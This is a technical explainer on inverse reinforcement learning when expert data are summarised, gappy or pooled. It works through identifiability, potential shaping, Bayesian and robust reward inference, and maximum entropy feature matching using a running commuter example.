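# Learning Reward Functions from Summarised, Incomplete or Pooled Expert Data

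## What does reward learning normally need, and what is often missing?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a numerical score for good and bad outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward from the behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed it in 1998, partly to model human and animal behaviour, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

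Researchers have since used IRL to teach a model helicopter aerobatics from an expert's flights, predict taxi drivers' routes and anticipate how pedestrians will move. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. In 2024, Barnes and colleagues fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

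Reward learning usually starts from a detailed record of where the expert was and what the expert did at each step. Much behavioural data is less detailed. The total time may have been kept but not the steps, the tracker may have lost its signal halfway, or the only surviving figures may be counts over a whole city.

### States, actions and rewards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) uses as its motivating example a commuter called Alice, who can stand for the expert. She drives from home to work by any reasonable route. The routes pass through different scenery, and she likes some kinds more than others.

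The standard description of her situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states S, here the places where Alice can be;
- a set of actions A, here the turns she can take;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s (the ring road is clear on most mornings and jammed on some);
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state or state-action pair, for instance a small penalty for every minute of driving and a bonus for every minute beside the lake;
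- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how Alice got there. Her policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each turn at each place. One morning's drive is an episode, and its ordered list of states and actions, ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), is a trajectory or path. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if she takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state.

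IRL removes R from this list and tries to recover it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given the rest of the MDP. The definition assumes that every trajectory is "perfectly observed". Even with perfect observation, the answer is not unique, since a reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour.

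### Why not simply copy the expert?

Imitation learning aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour, whether or not it recovers the reward behind it. The most direct form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to fit a policy to pairs of states and actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares cloning with reward learning using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A cloned policy may reproduce a right turn at a particular junction but gives no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can apply it anywhere on the map. Small errors also compound in cloning, because each mistake takes the robot further from the situations in the demonstrations.

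The reward is also useful because it can remain valid when the environment changes. Economists have long relied on this in what they call structural estimation. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for decades with little variation, so past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates.

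Recovering a reward is harder than copying behaviour, though, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats reducing uncertainty about the reward and producing an apprentice that performs well under it as separate objectives. When there is little expert data, a model can copy the expert closely and still get the reward badly wrong. For example, a simulated Alice might match the real Alice's travel times to the minute but prefer quite different scenery.

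### The soft-optimal expert

To infer an expert's reward function from behaviour, a learner needs a model of how the expert chooses actions given a reward function. The simplest model assumes that the expert always takes the best action, so it doesn't allow for mistakes. If Alice misses a turn once, her behaviour has probability zero under every reward function that makes the turn the best action, and the learner must discard those functions however well they explain her other mornings.

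Most current methods assume a soft-optimal expert instead, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

The temperature λ controls how reliably she picks the better action. As λ approaches zero, she always takes the best action, and as λ grows, her choices approach random. (Many papers write β for 1/λ.) Her choice probabilities depend only on the differences in value between actions. With λ = 1 and two roads, she takes the better road 73% of the time if it is better by one unit, and 88% of the time if it is better by two.

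Rawat and Rust describe several explanations for the randomness in Alice's choices. In the economists' version, Alice optimises exactly, but her reward includes a component that only she observes, for example because it rained or she had a parcel to post. If these hidden components follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, then to an outsider her choices follow exactly the formula above. Much of the machine-learning literature gets the same formula by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, though Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why a person would care about such a bonus. The earliest Bayesian work treats the randomness as error. It uses the ordinary Q, computed as if all later choices would be perfect, whereas the other two versions use a "soft" Q that allows for randomness in later choices.

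With the soft Q, no discounting and actions whose outcomes are certain, the probability of a whole path is proportional to exp(total reward / λ), as in maximum entropy IRL. With the ordinary Q, two paths of equal total reward can have different probabilities because one passes more side roads. A hidden reason and a taste for randomness, however, give identical choice probabilities, so no amount of driving data could distinguish them.

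### From one reward to a distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. Their method returns a probability for every candidate reward where earlier ones had returned a single best guess. The learner starts with a prior P(R), computes the likelihood P(D | R) of the data D under each reward, and combines them by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

Suppose the lake road takes Alice thirty minutes and the ring road takes twenty. Under one candidate reward, she enjoys the water and values the lake road one unit more than the ring road. Under the other, she cares only about time and values the lake road one unit less. With λ = 1, she takes the lake road with probability 73% under the first reward and 27% under the second. A learner who starts with even odds and sees her take the lake road once should assign 73% probability to the first reward. After seeing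 her take it three times, the learner should assign 95%.

In realistic problems the candidate rewards form a continuous space, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an exact posterior exists only in a few special cases. Researchers therefore draw samples from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it. Both approaches are manageable because the full trajectory is observed. The likelihood of a path is a product with one factor π(a_t | s_t) for each step, and the transition probabilities cancel when they do not depend on the reward. If some steps are missing, their factors cannot be computed.

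### The summary function

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski ask what an observer could infer about Alice's taste in scenery from only the duration of her commute. If the commute takes thirty minutes and the lake road is the only route that takes that long, the duration identifies the route and no relevant information is lost. But if a road past some warehouses also takes thirty minutes, the observer has to consider both routes.

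To cover these cases together, they place a summary function σ between the true trajectory and the observer. σ(ξ) is a probability distribution over possible records given the trajectory ξ, so it covers both noisy measurement and deliberate summarising. For a complete record, σ is the identity. For Alice, it extracts the duration. The scheme also covers two older settings, one where records hold only feature expectations (the average total of each reward-relevant feature per episode) and one where records give a probability distribution over the state at each step.

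The function σ describes what information the outside observer lacks. Alice may also lack information, such as whether there is a jam around the corner, but that is part of her decision problem and calls for a different model of her behaviour. The observer also has to know σ, or at least be able to run it on simulated trajectories. If σ is unknown, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest estimating it from any cases that have full paths.

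Five kinds of reduced data come up repeatedly:

| Kind of record | What is left | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One summary per episode | A number or a short list for each episode | The time a computer user takes to find a menu item |
| Path with gaps | An ordered record with missing stretches | A GPS trace that drops out in a tunnel |
| States without actions | The sequence of situations | A video of someone cooking |
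| Population totals | Counts over many people, with no individual paths | Hourly vehicle counts on each road |
| Data pooled over people | Records from many experts in one set | Performance metrics from all the players of a game |

The menu example comes from Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, who model how a person's eyes search a drop-down menu. Eye-tracking is often too inaccurate to follow the search on small menus, but a computer can easily time the interval between opening the menu and clicking the item. Their data consist of that time and whether the item was in the menu.

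When GPS drops out, the driver's states and actions both go unrecorded, although the map and the elapsed time limit where the driver could have been. Video records states but not the actions that caused them. For example, it shows a pan moving left but not the force that moved it. A viewer could infer the action from the transition if each action led to a different next state, but often several actions lead to nearly the same one.

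For a task time, a broken GPS trace or a video, σ acts on one trajectory at a time. For traffic counts, σ must act on a whole population's trajectories at once, which extends Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's definition. The counts don't identify individual cars, so 400 cars on the ring road at 8:00 and 400 on the bridge at 8:30 may be the same cars or entirely different ones.

Pooled data can be deficient even when every step is recorded. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that many methods implicitly assume a single expert. If a game's players want different things, fitting one reward to all of them may produce a compromise that describes none of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) drops this assumption by letting the reward weights vary between trajectories. Data can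 also be both summarised and pooled, as when a studio keeps only final scores without player names.

### Why full records are scarce

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski list several reasons why full paths are often missing. Objects block the view, and sensors saturate. Fine-grained measurement costs money, and logging a user's clicks is much easier than tracking their eyes or asking them to think aloud. Full paths take up storage, so database designers tend to keep only the features that seem relevant at the time. A remote device may lack the bandwidth to send more. Sometimes a third party owns the measuring equipment and the researcher cannot change it. Existing datasets rarely contain full paths unless someone collected them for IRL.

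People may also withhold data deliberately. Privacy rules may allow an organisation to release only summaries that identify nobody. An adversary has good reason to hide her moves, as players of poker or the strategy game StarCraft do when the rules allow it.

The cause of missing data matters for inference because it determines σ. Gaps from a tracker that fails at random moments only remove information, but gaps from one that fails in tunnels are also evidence of where the car was. Similarly, a poker player's decision to conceal a hand may depend on the hand. A learner that treats such informative gaps as random uses the wrong σ, and its posterior can be confident but wrong.

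### Computable, identifiable, intended

The algorithmic difficulty in computing a reward from reduced data is that the number of trajectories that could have produced a summary grows exponentially with their length. An exact calculation quickly requires too much computation, so much of the technical work is on methods that avoid it.

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would single it out, or at least single out one class of equivalent rewards. This depends on the information in the data, so a faster computer does not help. If Alice's lake road and warehouse road are alike in everything but the view, no number of recorded durations will show which view she prefers, though a few complete trajectories would. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski accept that some choices of σ leave too little information, and they recommend computing the full posterior because its width shows how much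 uncertainty remains. The width alone does not separate the uncertainty caused by the summary from the uncertainty that would remain with the full record.

A reward can pass both tests and still not be what the expert wanted. For example, Alice may take the warehouse road because her navigation app sends her that way. If we model all her choices as expressing preferences, we will infer that she likes warehouses, and more mornings of the same data will only make us more confident in that estimate.

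## Which rewards cannot be told apart even with full trajectories?

Suppose an observer records every turn Alice makes, on enough mornings to know her policy exactly. The observer still could not work out her reward, because many different rewards lead a soft-optimal expert to exactly the same choice probabilities. Summaries and gaps can only add to this ambiguity, so it is the baseline for judging how much more ambiguity reduced data introduce.

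### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is one way to change a reward without changing behaviour. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. If the lakeside has potential 10 and everywhere else has potential 0, then without discounting Alice gains 10 on reaching the lake and loses 10 on leaving it, so a commute that starts and ends elsewhere has the same total reward as before. With discounting, the additions over an endless episode sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, which Alice's actions cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP.

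### What a policy determines

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards produce a given soft-optimal policy in a given environment. With the temperature λ set to 1, they are the rewards of the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

where ν is any function of the state and the expectation runs over the next state s′ after action a. Setting λ to 1 is only a choice of units. As van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out, choices cannot separate the scale of the reward from the temperature, since doubling both changes nothing.

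The proof uses the soft value of a state, defined as V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)). The soft-optimal choice rule is then log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). By definition, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. Substituting this expression for Q into the choice rule and solving for r gives the formula, with ν = V.

Conversely, for any ν, if r is defined by the formula, then r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] equals log π(a | s) + ν(s). Exponentiating this, summing over actions and taking the logarithm gives ν(s), because the probabilities sum to one. So ν satisfies the equation that defines V. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V = ν and an expert with this reward follows π.

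The ambiguity arises because each choice depends on the sum of the reward the expert gets now and the value of where she ends up. Her policy shows how these sums compare across actions, but not how each sum divides. Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. For a city with 10,000 junctions and three possible turns at each, perfect knowledge of Alice's driving would leave 10,000 of the 30,000 rewards undetermined.

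Economists had studied the same problem earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) credits the classical identification result for their dynamic discrete choice models to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). That result also applies to maximum entropy IRL, which gives the same choice probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite state and action spaces to continuous ones.

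### A two-state example

An expert moves between two places, A and B, with γ = 0.9. In A she stays with probability 0.8 and goes to B with probability 0.2. In B she stays or returns to A with probability 0.5 each. Every move succeeds. The table gives three rewards that produce this policy. Each uses a different value of ν(B), and ν(A) = 0 in all three.

| ν(B) | Stay in A | Go to B | Stay in B | Return to A | "Go" when it always works | "Go" when it works half the time |
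|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | −0.22 | −10.61 | 0.31 | 9.31 | 20% | 0.34% |
| −10 | −0.22 | 7.39 | −1.69 | −10.69 | 20% | 88% |

The last column shows what happens if the environment changes so that "go" leaves her in A half the time, while her reward for each action stays the same. The three rewards now lead to different behaviour.

In the second row, the reward for going is −10.61, and she sometimes goes because being in B is worth 10, or 9 after discounting. When half her attempts fail, she takes the full penalty every time but reaches B only half as often. In the first row, B is worth no more to her than A, so a failed attempt leaves her no worse off than a successful one, and she tries as often as before. In the third row, she enjoys going but being in B is bad, so a failed attempt gives her the reward for going without putting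 her in B.

This is consistent with the 1999 result that shaping is harmless in every MDP, because the original shaping term depends on the state she reaches. If the second reward took that form, she would lose 1.61 for trying and a further 9 only on arriving in B. She would then still choose "go" 20% of the time in the new environment. A reward that depends only on the state and action has the old environment's success rate built into it. The data contain no failed attempts, so they cannot show which version is correct.

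### Experts who always choose the best action

A fully optimal expert reveals even less. If Alice takes the lake road every morning, the observer learns that she prefers it but not by how much. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about experts who always take the best action and about experts who usually do but occasionally act at random. In both cases, the policy shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

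Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the resulting set precisely. A reward R produces the same optimal actions if there is some function Ψ of the state with

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal. For the soft-optimal expert, each action's reward had to satisfy an equation. Here the unchosen actions satisfy only an inequality, so the reward for each of them can be lower by any amount. Cao and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the expert's action in each state earns any positive number and every other action earns zero. The all-zero reward fits an optimal expert too, but it cannot explain the soft-optimal expert above, who would then have chosen between A's two actions with equal probability.

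So an expert who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who does not. How often Alice takes the worse road shows how much worse it is, if the formula for her mistakes is right.

### Which data leave more open

Skalse and colleagues extend this analysis to other kinds of data. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. Two rewards are indistinguishable if f returns the same thing for both. Their rewards can depend on the next state as well as the state and action, which allows one more kind of ambiguity. If an action can lead to several next states, the reward can rise for one and fall for another without changing the expert's policy, as long as the average stays the same. The reward for next states that the action never reaches can take any value.

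| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices of a fully optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a soft-optimal expert | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among next states |
| The exact total reward of every episode | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable moves |
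| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of path | Rewards for impossible moves |

The noise in the last two rows helps for the same reason Alice's mistakes do. If a person judges one path better than another 73% of the time, the percentage measures the gap between them, whereas a noiseless judge reveals only the order. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on repeating each comparison without limit.

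We can also order data sources by which rewards they can tell apart. Suppose that one record can be computed from another, as the duration of Alice's commute can be computed from her full path. If two rewards produce the same distribution of paths, they must also produce the same distribution of durations. Durations therefore cannot tell apart any rewards that paths cannot, and the same holds for any summary that depends only on the path. Durations may also fail to tell apart rewards that paths would, as with the lake road and the warehouse road. This ambiguity adds to the shaping ambiguity that exists even with full paths.

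The argument fails if the record includes something that the path does not determine. For example, Alice might rate each commute out of ten. Her ratings are not a function of her route, so they could resolve ambiguity that a complete log of her driving leaves open. The ordering is also partial, because two sources may each distinguish rewards that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either one alone. But they add that most sources leave similar ambiguities if all the data come from one environment.

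Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They measure ambiguity by the volume of weights that still fit the feedback. In an illustration with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest volume because each one rules out many alternatives, whereas with unlimited feedback, comparisons between trajectories left the smallest volume. Even unlimited feedback in one environment left some ambiguity, part of which experts in several environments can remove.

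### Which uses the ambiguity harms

The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the set leads to the same result in the intended use. This is true of the most common use, computing an optimal policy for the same environment.

Comparing policies in the same environment is also safe if the expert is soft-optimal. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value between two policies is identifiable even though the reward is not. Changing ν adds the average of ν over the starting states to every policy's value, which cancels in the comparison. An analyst can therefore use log π(a | s) as if it were the reward. In the two-state example, when starting in A, always staying there is worth 9.5 units more than moving back and forth forever under all three rewards.

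We can also predict what an expert will do when an option is removed. If the city closes the lake road and every other road still leads where it did, the shaping terms cancel as before, and all the candidate rewards give the same forecast of Alice's new route. Van der Laan and colleagues derive estimators for cases like this, where an expert chooses again from a smaller set of actions. These predictions assume that Alice is soft-optimal. If she had always taken the lake road, we could not tell from her record which road was her second choice.

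The candidate rewards can disagree when actions have new consequences, as they did when "go" began to fail. They also disagree if the lake road stays open but jams more often. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. For any state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, and any numbers assigned to those pairs, some reward fits the old data perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected values in the new environment. Without further assumptions, then, the old data guarantee nothing about these actions. Changing the discount factor γ can also make the candidates disagree, because terms that cancel at one value of γ generally do not cancel at another.

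The reward also may not describe what the expert likes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the simple example of someone who moves from A to B, who may like B or may dislike A. In the table above, returning to A is the best outcome for the expert under the second reward and the worst under the third, and her behaviour supports both rewards equally.

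### Fixing the reward by assumption

An analyst who needs a single reward must add an assumption to the data. Econometricians usually fix the reward of one reference action in every state, which gives one equation per state, enough to determine ν. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward under some reference policy, and they suggest that domain knowledge may guide the choice. For instance, it may be reasonable to assign zero reward to an outside option.

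Such a normalisation does no harm in the safe uses, but it determines the answer in the others. Suppose we assign zero to staying in both A and B. The reward for going is then −5.62 and the reward for returning is 4.23. This reward function fits the expert as well as the other three do, and it predicts that she will choose "go" 3.4% of the time if "go" works only half the time. That forecast is credible only if staying is worth the same to her in both places.

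Another common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the reward. Data can also contradict the restriction, which is an advantage. In the example, no state-only reward fits the expert's behaviour, because her even choice in B would imply that A and B have equal future value, while her preference for staying in A would imply that they do not.

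Cao and colleagues show that behaviour can also identify the reward up to a constant if the episode has a fixed end, the final reward is known and the reward does not change over time. Moves must be varied enough, and it must be possible to reach every state by a common time. The last two choices of the expert in A and B would suffice. At the last choice, she considers only the immediate reward because the future is worth nothing. At the one before, she also considers where she will be for the last choice. An observer can use the change in her odds of going to work out how much better it is to be in B than in A, but must know how many steps remained at each choice.

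If the reward may change at every step, this information is lost and the ambiguity grows. Shehab and colleagues suggest choosing the reward that changes as few times as possible, or one built from as few features as possible. They give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for finding a reward with the fewest changes. The result relies on the assumption that the expert's goals were that stable.

### Keeping the whole set

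An analyst can avoid picking one reward by reporting the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour under the assumed model of the expert. This does not hide the ambiguity, but the set is hard to use because it is unbounded and, as Shehab and colleagues note, there is no general agreement on how to choose a reward from it.

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each reward in the feasible set. But two rewards that produce the same policy give every dataset the same likelihood, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. With full trajectories, the posterior narrows to the feasible set and keeps the prior's shape within it.

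The choice of prior therefore matters however much data there are. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that a common and apparently neutral choice, a uniform prior with each reward between −1 and 1, can make some policies more probable than others before any expert behaviour is observed. They instead use a uniform prior over rewards whose values and advantages (how far each action falls short of the best) stay within fixed bounds, which gives all the relevant policies equal weight in the original environment.

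With this prior, the centroid of the feasible set, which is its average reward, is log π(a | s), up to rescaling, for a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state. The formula has no ν term because ν ranges evenly over positive and negative values and so averages to zero. For a fully optimal expert, the centroid gives 1 to the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 to her other actions there. An analyst can find the policy with the lowest average loss over the set by planning with the centroid, because a policy's value is linear in the reward.

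The centroid is easy to estimate, but it rewards the expert's actions themselves. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in small grid worlds where the new environment reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the places she had visited. In the two-state example, the centroid is the first row of the table, which is why its forecast for "go" stays at 20%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly prove that a standard form of IRL, when restricted to rewards that are logarithms of policies, gives the same result as behaviour cloning, which fits the policy directly by maximum likelihood. Averaging over the set therefore loses much of the advantage a reward was supposed to have over a copy of the expert's behaviour.

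### Preparing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take a more cautious approach. For each decision, they find the reward in the feasible set under which it would do worst, and they choose the decision whose worst case is least bad. They call the loss in that worst case the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use. Suppose the task is to forecast how often the expert will choose "go" after the change, and the three rewards in the table are the only candidates. The robust forecast is 44%, halfway between the extremes, and it could be wrong by up to 44 percentage points, so the data are nearly useless for this question.

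If the decision is which reward to choose, the robust choice is a kind of centre of the feasible set. This centre may lie outside the set, in which case the robust choice does not explain the expert's behaviour.

The two papers, by the same authors, disagree about worst-case methods. The centroid paper criticises them as potentially too conservative, hard to compute and dependent on an arbitrary bound on the rewards. The robustness paper favours them because the problem gives no probabilities for the candidate rewards. The second argument seems stronger where a bad outcome would be serious, because the centroid's probabilities come from bounds chosen for convenience, not from evidence about the expert.

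Uninformativeness also measures how much is lost by reducing the data. Replacing full paths with a summary computed from them can enlarge the feasible set but never shrink it, so the worst-case loss either stays the same or rises. If it stays the same, the summary is as good as the full paths for that use, however many extra rewards are now feasible.

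## When is a summary as good as the full record?

Suppose Alice has three routes to work. The park route is scenic and takes 30 minutes. The street route takes 30 minutes and the motorway takes 20, and neither is scenic. Her reward for a trip is w·scenery − c·minutes, where scenery is 1 on the park route and 0 on the others. Over a year, she takes the park route on 25% of trips, the street on 25% and the motorway on 50%.

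An observer could keep the full log of her trips, or only two averages, 0.25 for scenery and 25 for minutes. Under some common assumptions, these averages are a sufficient statistic. This means that the likelihood ratio between any two rewards is the same whether the observer has the log or only the averages, so the log adds no information about w and c.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a program to perform as well as a demonstrator on tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down a reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s) of known features, for example whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The expected total reward of a policy is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is its vector of feature expectations:

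μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)]

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the reward weights are. If their feature expectation vectors are at most ε apart, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one, their rewards also differ by at most ε. An apprentice can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's reward weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is at most ε. It then mixes the policies, picking one at random at the start of each episode, so that the average features come close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed for their guarantee depends on the number of features but not on the number of states.

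Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. A perfect optimiser in Alice's place would use all three routes only if she were indifferent between them, which requires w = c = 0. The apprentice can still reproduce Alice's averages by mixing policies, but the weights it used to find those policies are not estimates of her tastes.

### Why the averages suffice

Different behaviours can also match the same averages. If minutes were the only feature, an average of 25 would fit a driver who split her trips evenly between the street and the motorway and never drove through the park. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, among all those that match the expert's averages. Here this distribution would divide the 30-minute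 trips equally between park and street, because the averages favour neither.

If every action has a certain outcome, the chosen distribution has the form

P(ξ) = exp(θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

where φ(ξ) is the vector of feature totals along the path, θ is the vector of weights and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ) over all available paths. This is also how a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 behaves, so we can treat θ as an estimate of her reward.

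The log-likelihood per trip is θ·φ̄ − log Z(θ), where φ̄ is the expert's average feature vector. The data enter only through φ̄, which is why the averages are sufficient. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature vector under the model, so the gradient is

φ̄ − E_θ[φ]

or the expert's average features minus the model's. A learner that starts with w = c = 0 expects Alice to take each route a third of the time, which gives averages of 0.33 for scenery and 26.7 for minutes. Her actual averages are lower, so the learner's first step lowers w and raises c. It stops when the averages match, at w = 0 and c = 0.069.

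The model's average is harder to compute when there are many paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all. They work backwards from the end states to get action probabilities, then forwards to get the expected number of visits to each state. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later gave an exact algorithm, which learned rewards better than the approximate algorithms did.

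Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, but the researchers described each path by only 22 totals, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips withheld from training, the model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel times. Because the trips had different destinations, they also had different available paths and values of Z. To reproduce the likelihood, an observer would therefore have to keep each trip's start and destination as well as the totals.

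### When the averages mislead

The averages are sufficient if the data come from a single reward, that reward is linear in exactly the recorded features, the model of behaviour is correct, and the learner knows the dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If Alice shares her car with someone who has different tastes, the first condition fails and the averages may describe neither driver.

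Linearity fails if, for example, Alice doesn't mind driving but hates being late, which happens when a trip takes more than 35 minutes. An average of 30 minutes could mean that she is never late or that she is late half the time. Only the log would show which. The log is also more useful if the list of features turns out to be incomplete. A researcher who later suspects that she avoids traffic lights can count them along each logged path.

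Abbeel and Ng show that, in such cases, the apprentice's loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the assumed reward. The apprentice can therefore still imitate the expert well if that error is small, but the estimated weights can be misleading if they include the effect of a missing feature.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) addresses the limits of rewards that are linear in hand-picked features. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with a non-linear reward, the learner compares the average derivative of the reward along the expert's paths with the average under the model. That derivative changes during learning, so the observer cannot choose a short list of totals in advance. Counts of how often the expert took each action in each state would still be enough for a fixed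 policy. Gleave and Toyer add that the non-linear version loses its maximum entropy justification, though it seems to work well in practice.

The model of behaviour matters even if the features are right. Ziebart and colleagues give an example of three paths with equal reward, two of which share their first road. Their model gives each path a probability of one third, while the older model based on the ordinary Q gives 50% to the separate path and 25% to each of the others.

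Suppose Alice first chooses between the motorway and the city, and then between the park and the street. The maximum entropy model explains her 25/25/50 split with c = 0.069. In the older model, the even split at the first junction means the best city route is as good as the motorway, so c = 0. Both models fit her choices perfectly, but only the maximum entropy model implies she dislikes time on the road.

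Such errors can also arise when an expert's hidden reasons don't behave like independent Gumbel noise. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) derives maximum entropy IRL as a special case of a broader model of drivers' choices by assuming that the hidden reasons do behave this way.

Mistaken assumptions about the dynamics can cause errors just as large. Suppose the motorway was closed on a quarter of mornings and the learner doesn't know this. Alice must have taken it on two thirds of the mornings when it was open to reach 50% overall, which implies c = 0.139, twice the learner's estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) estimates the rewards and the dynamics from the same demonstrations. Yearly averages would rarely contain enough information to do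 this, because they don't show which outcome followed which action.

### When outcomes are random

For environments with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation that multiplies exp(θ·φ(ξ)) by the probability of the outcomes along the path. Gleave and Toyer give an example where this fails. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to an outcome worth −100. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the failed one almost zero. The approximation therefore implies that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost always succeeds when it does. No policy could achieve this, because the shortcut fails half the time.

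Maximum causal entropy IRL (Ziebart and others, 2010) corrects the error by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time. This gives a soft-optimal policy whose Q averages over possible outcomes. In the example, the shortcut is worth −49.5, so the agent almost never takes it. The learner still adjusts the weights until the model's expected features match the expert's. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to large populations in which each agent responds to the population's overall behaviour.

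When outcomes are random, however, the totals from a limited number of trips are no longer sufficient. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on 70% of mornings and 40 minutes on the rest, an average of 26. Alice takes it ten times and meets six jams, so she spends 320 minutes driving instead of the expected 260. A learner that matches the total will treat the extra hour as evidence that she minds driving less than she does. The full record shows that she chose the motorway ten times, and the likelihood depends on the reward only through her choices.

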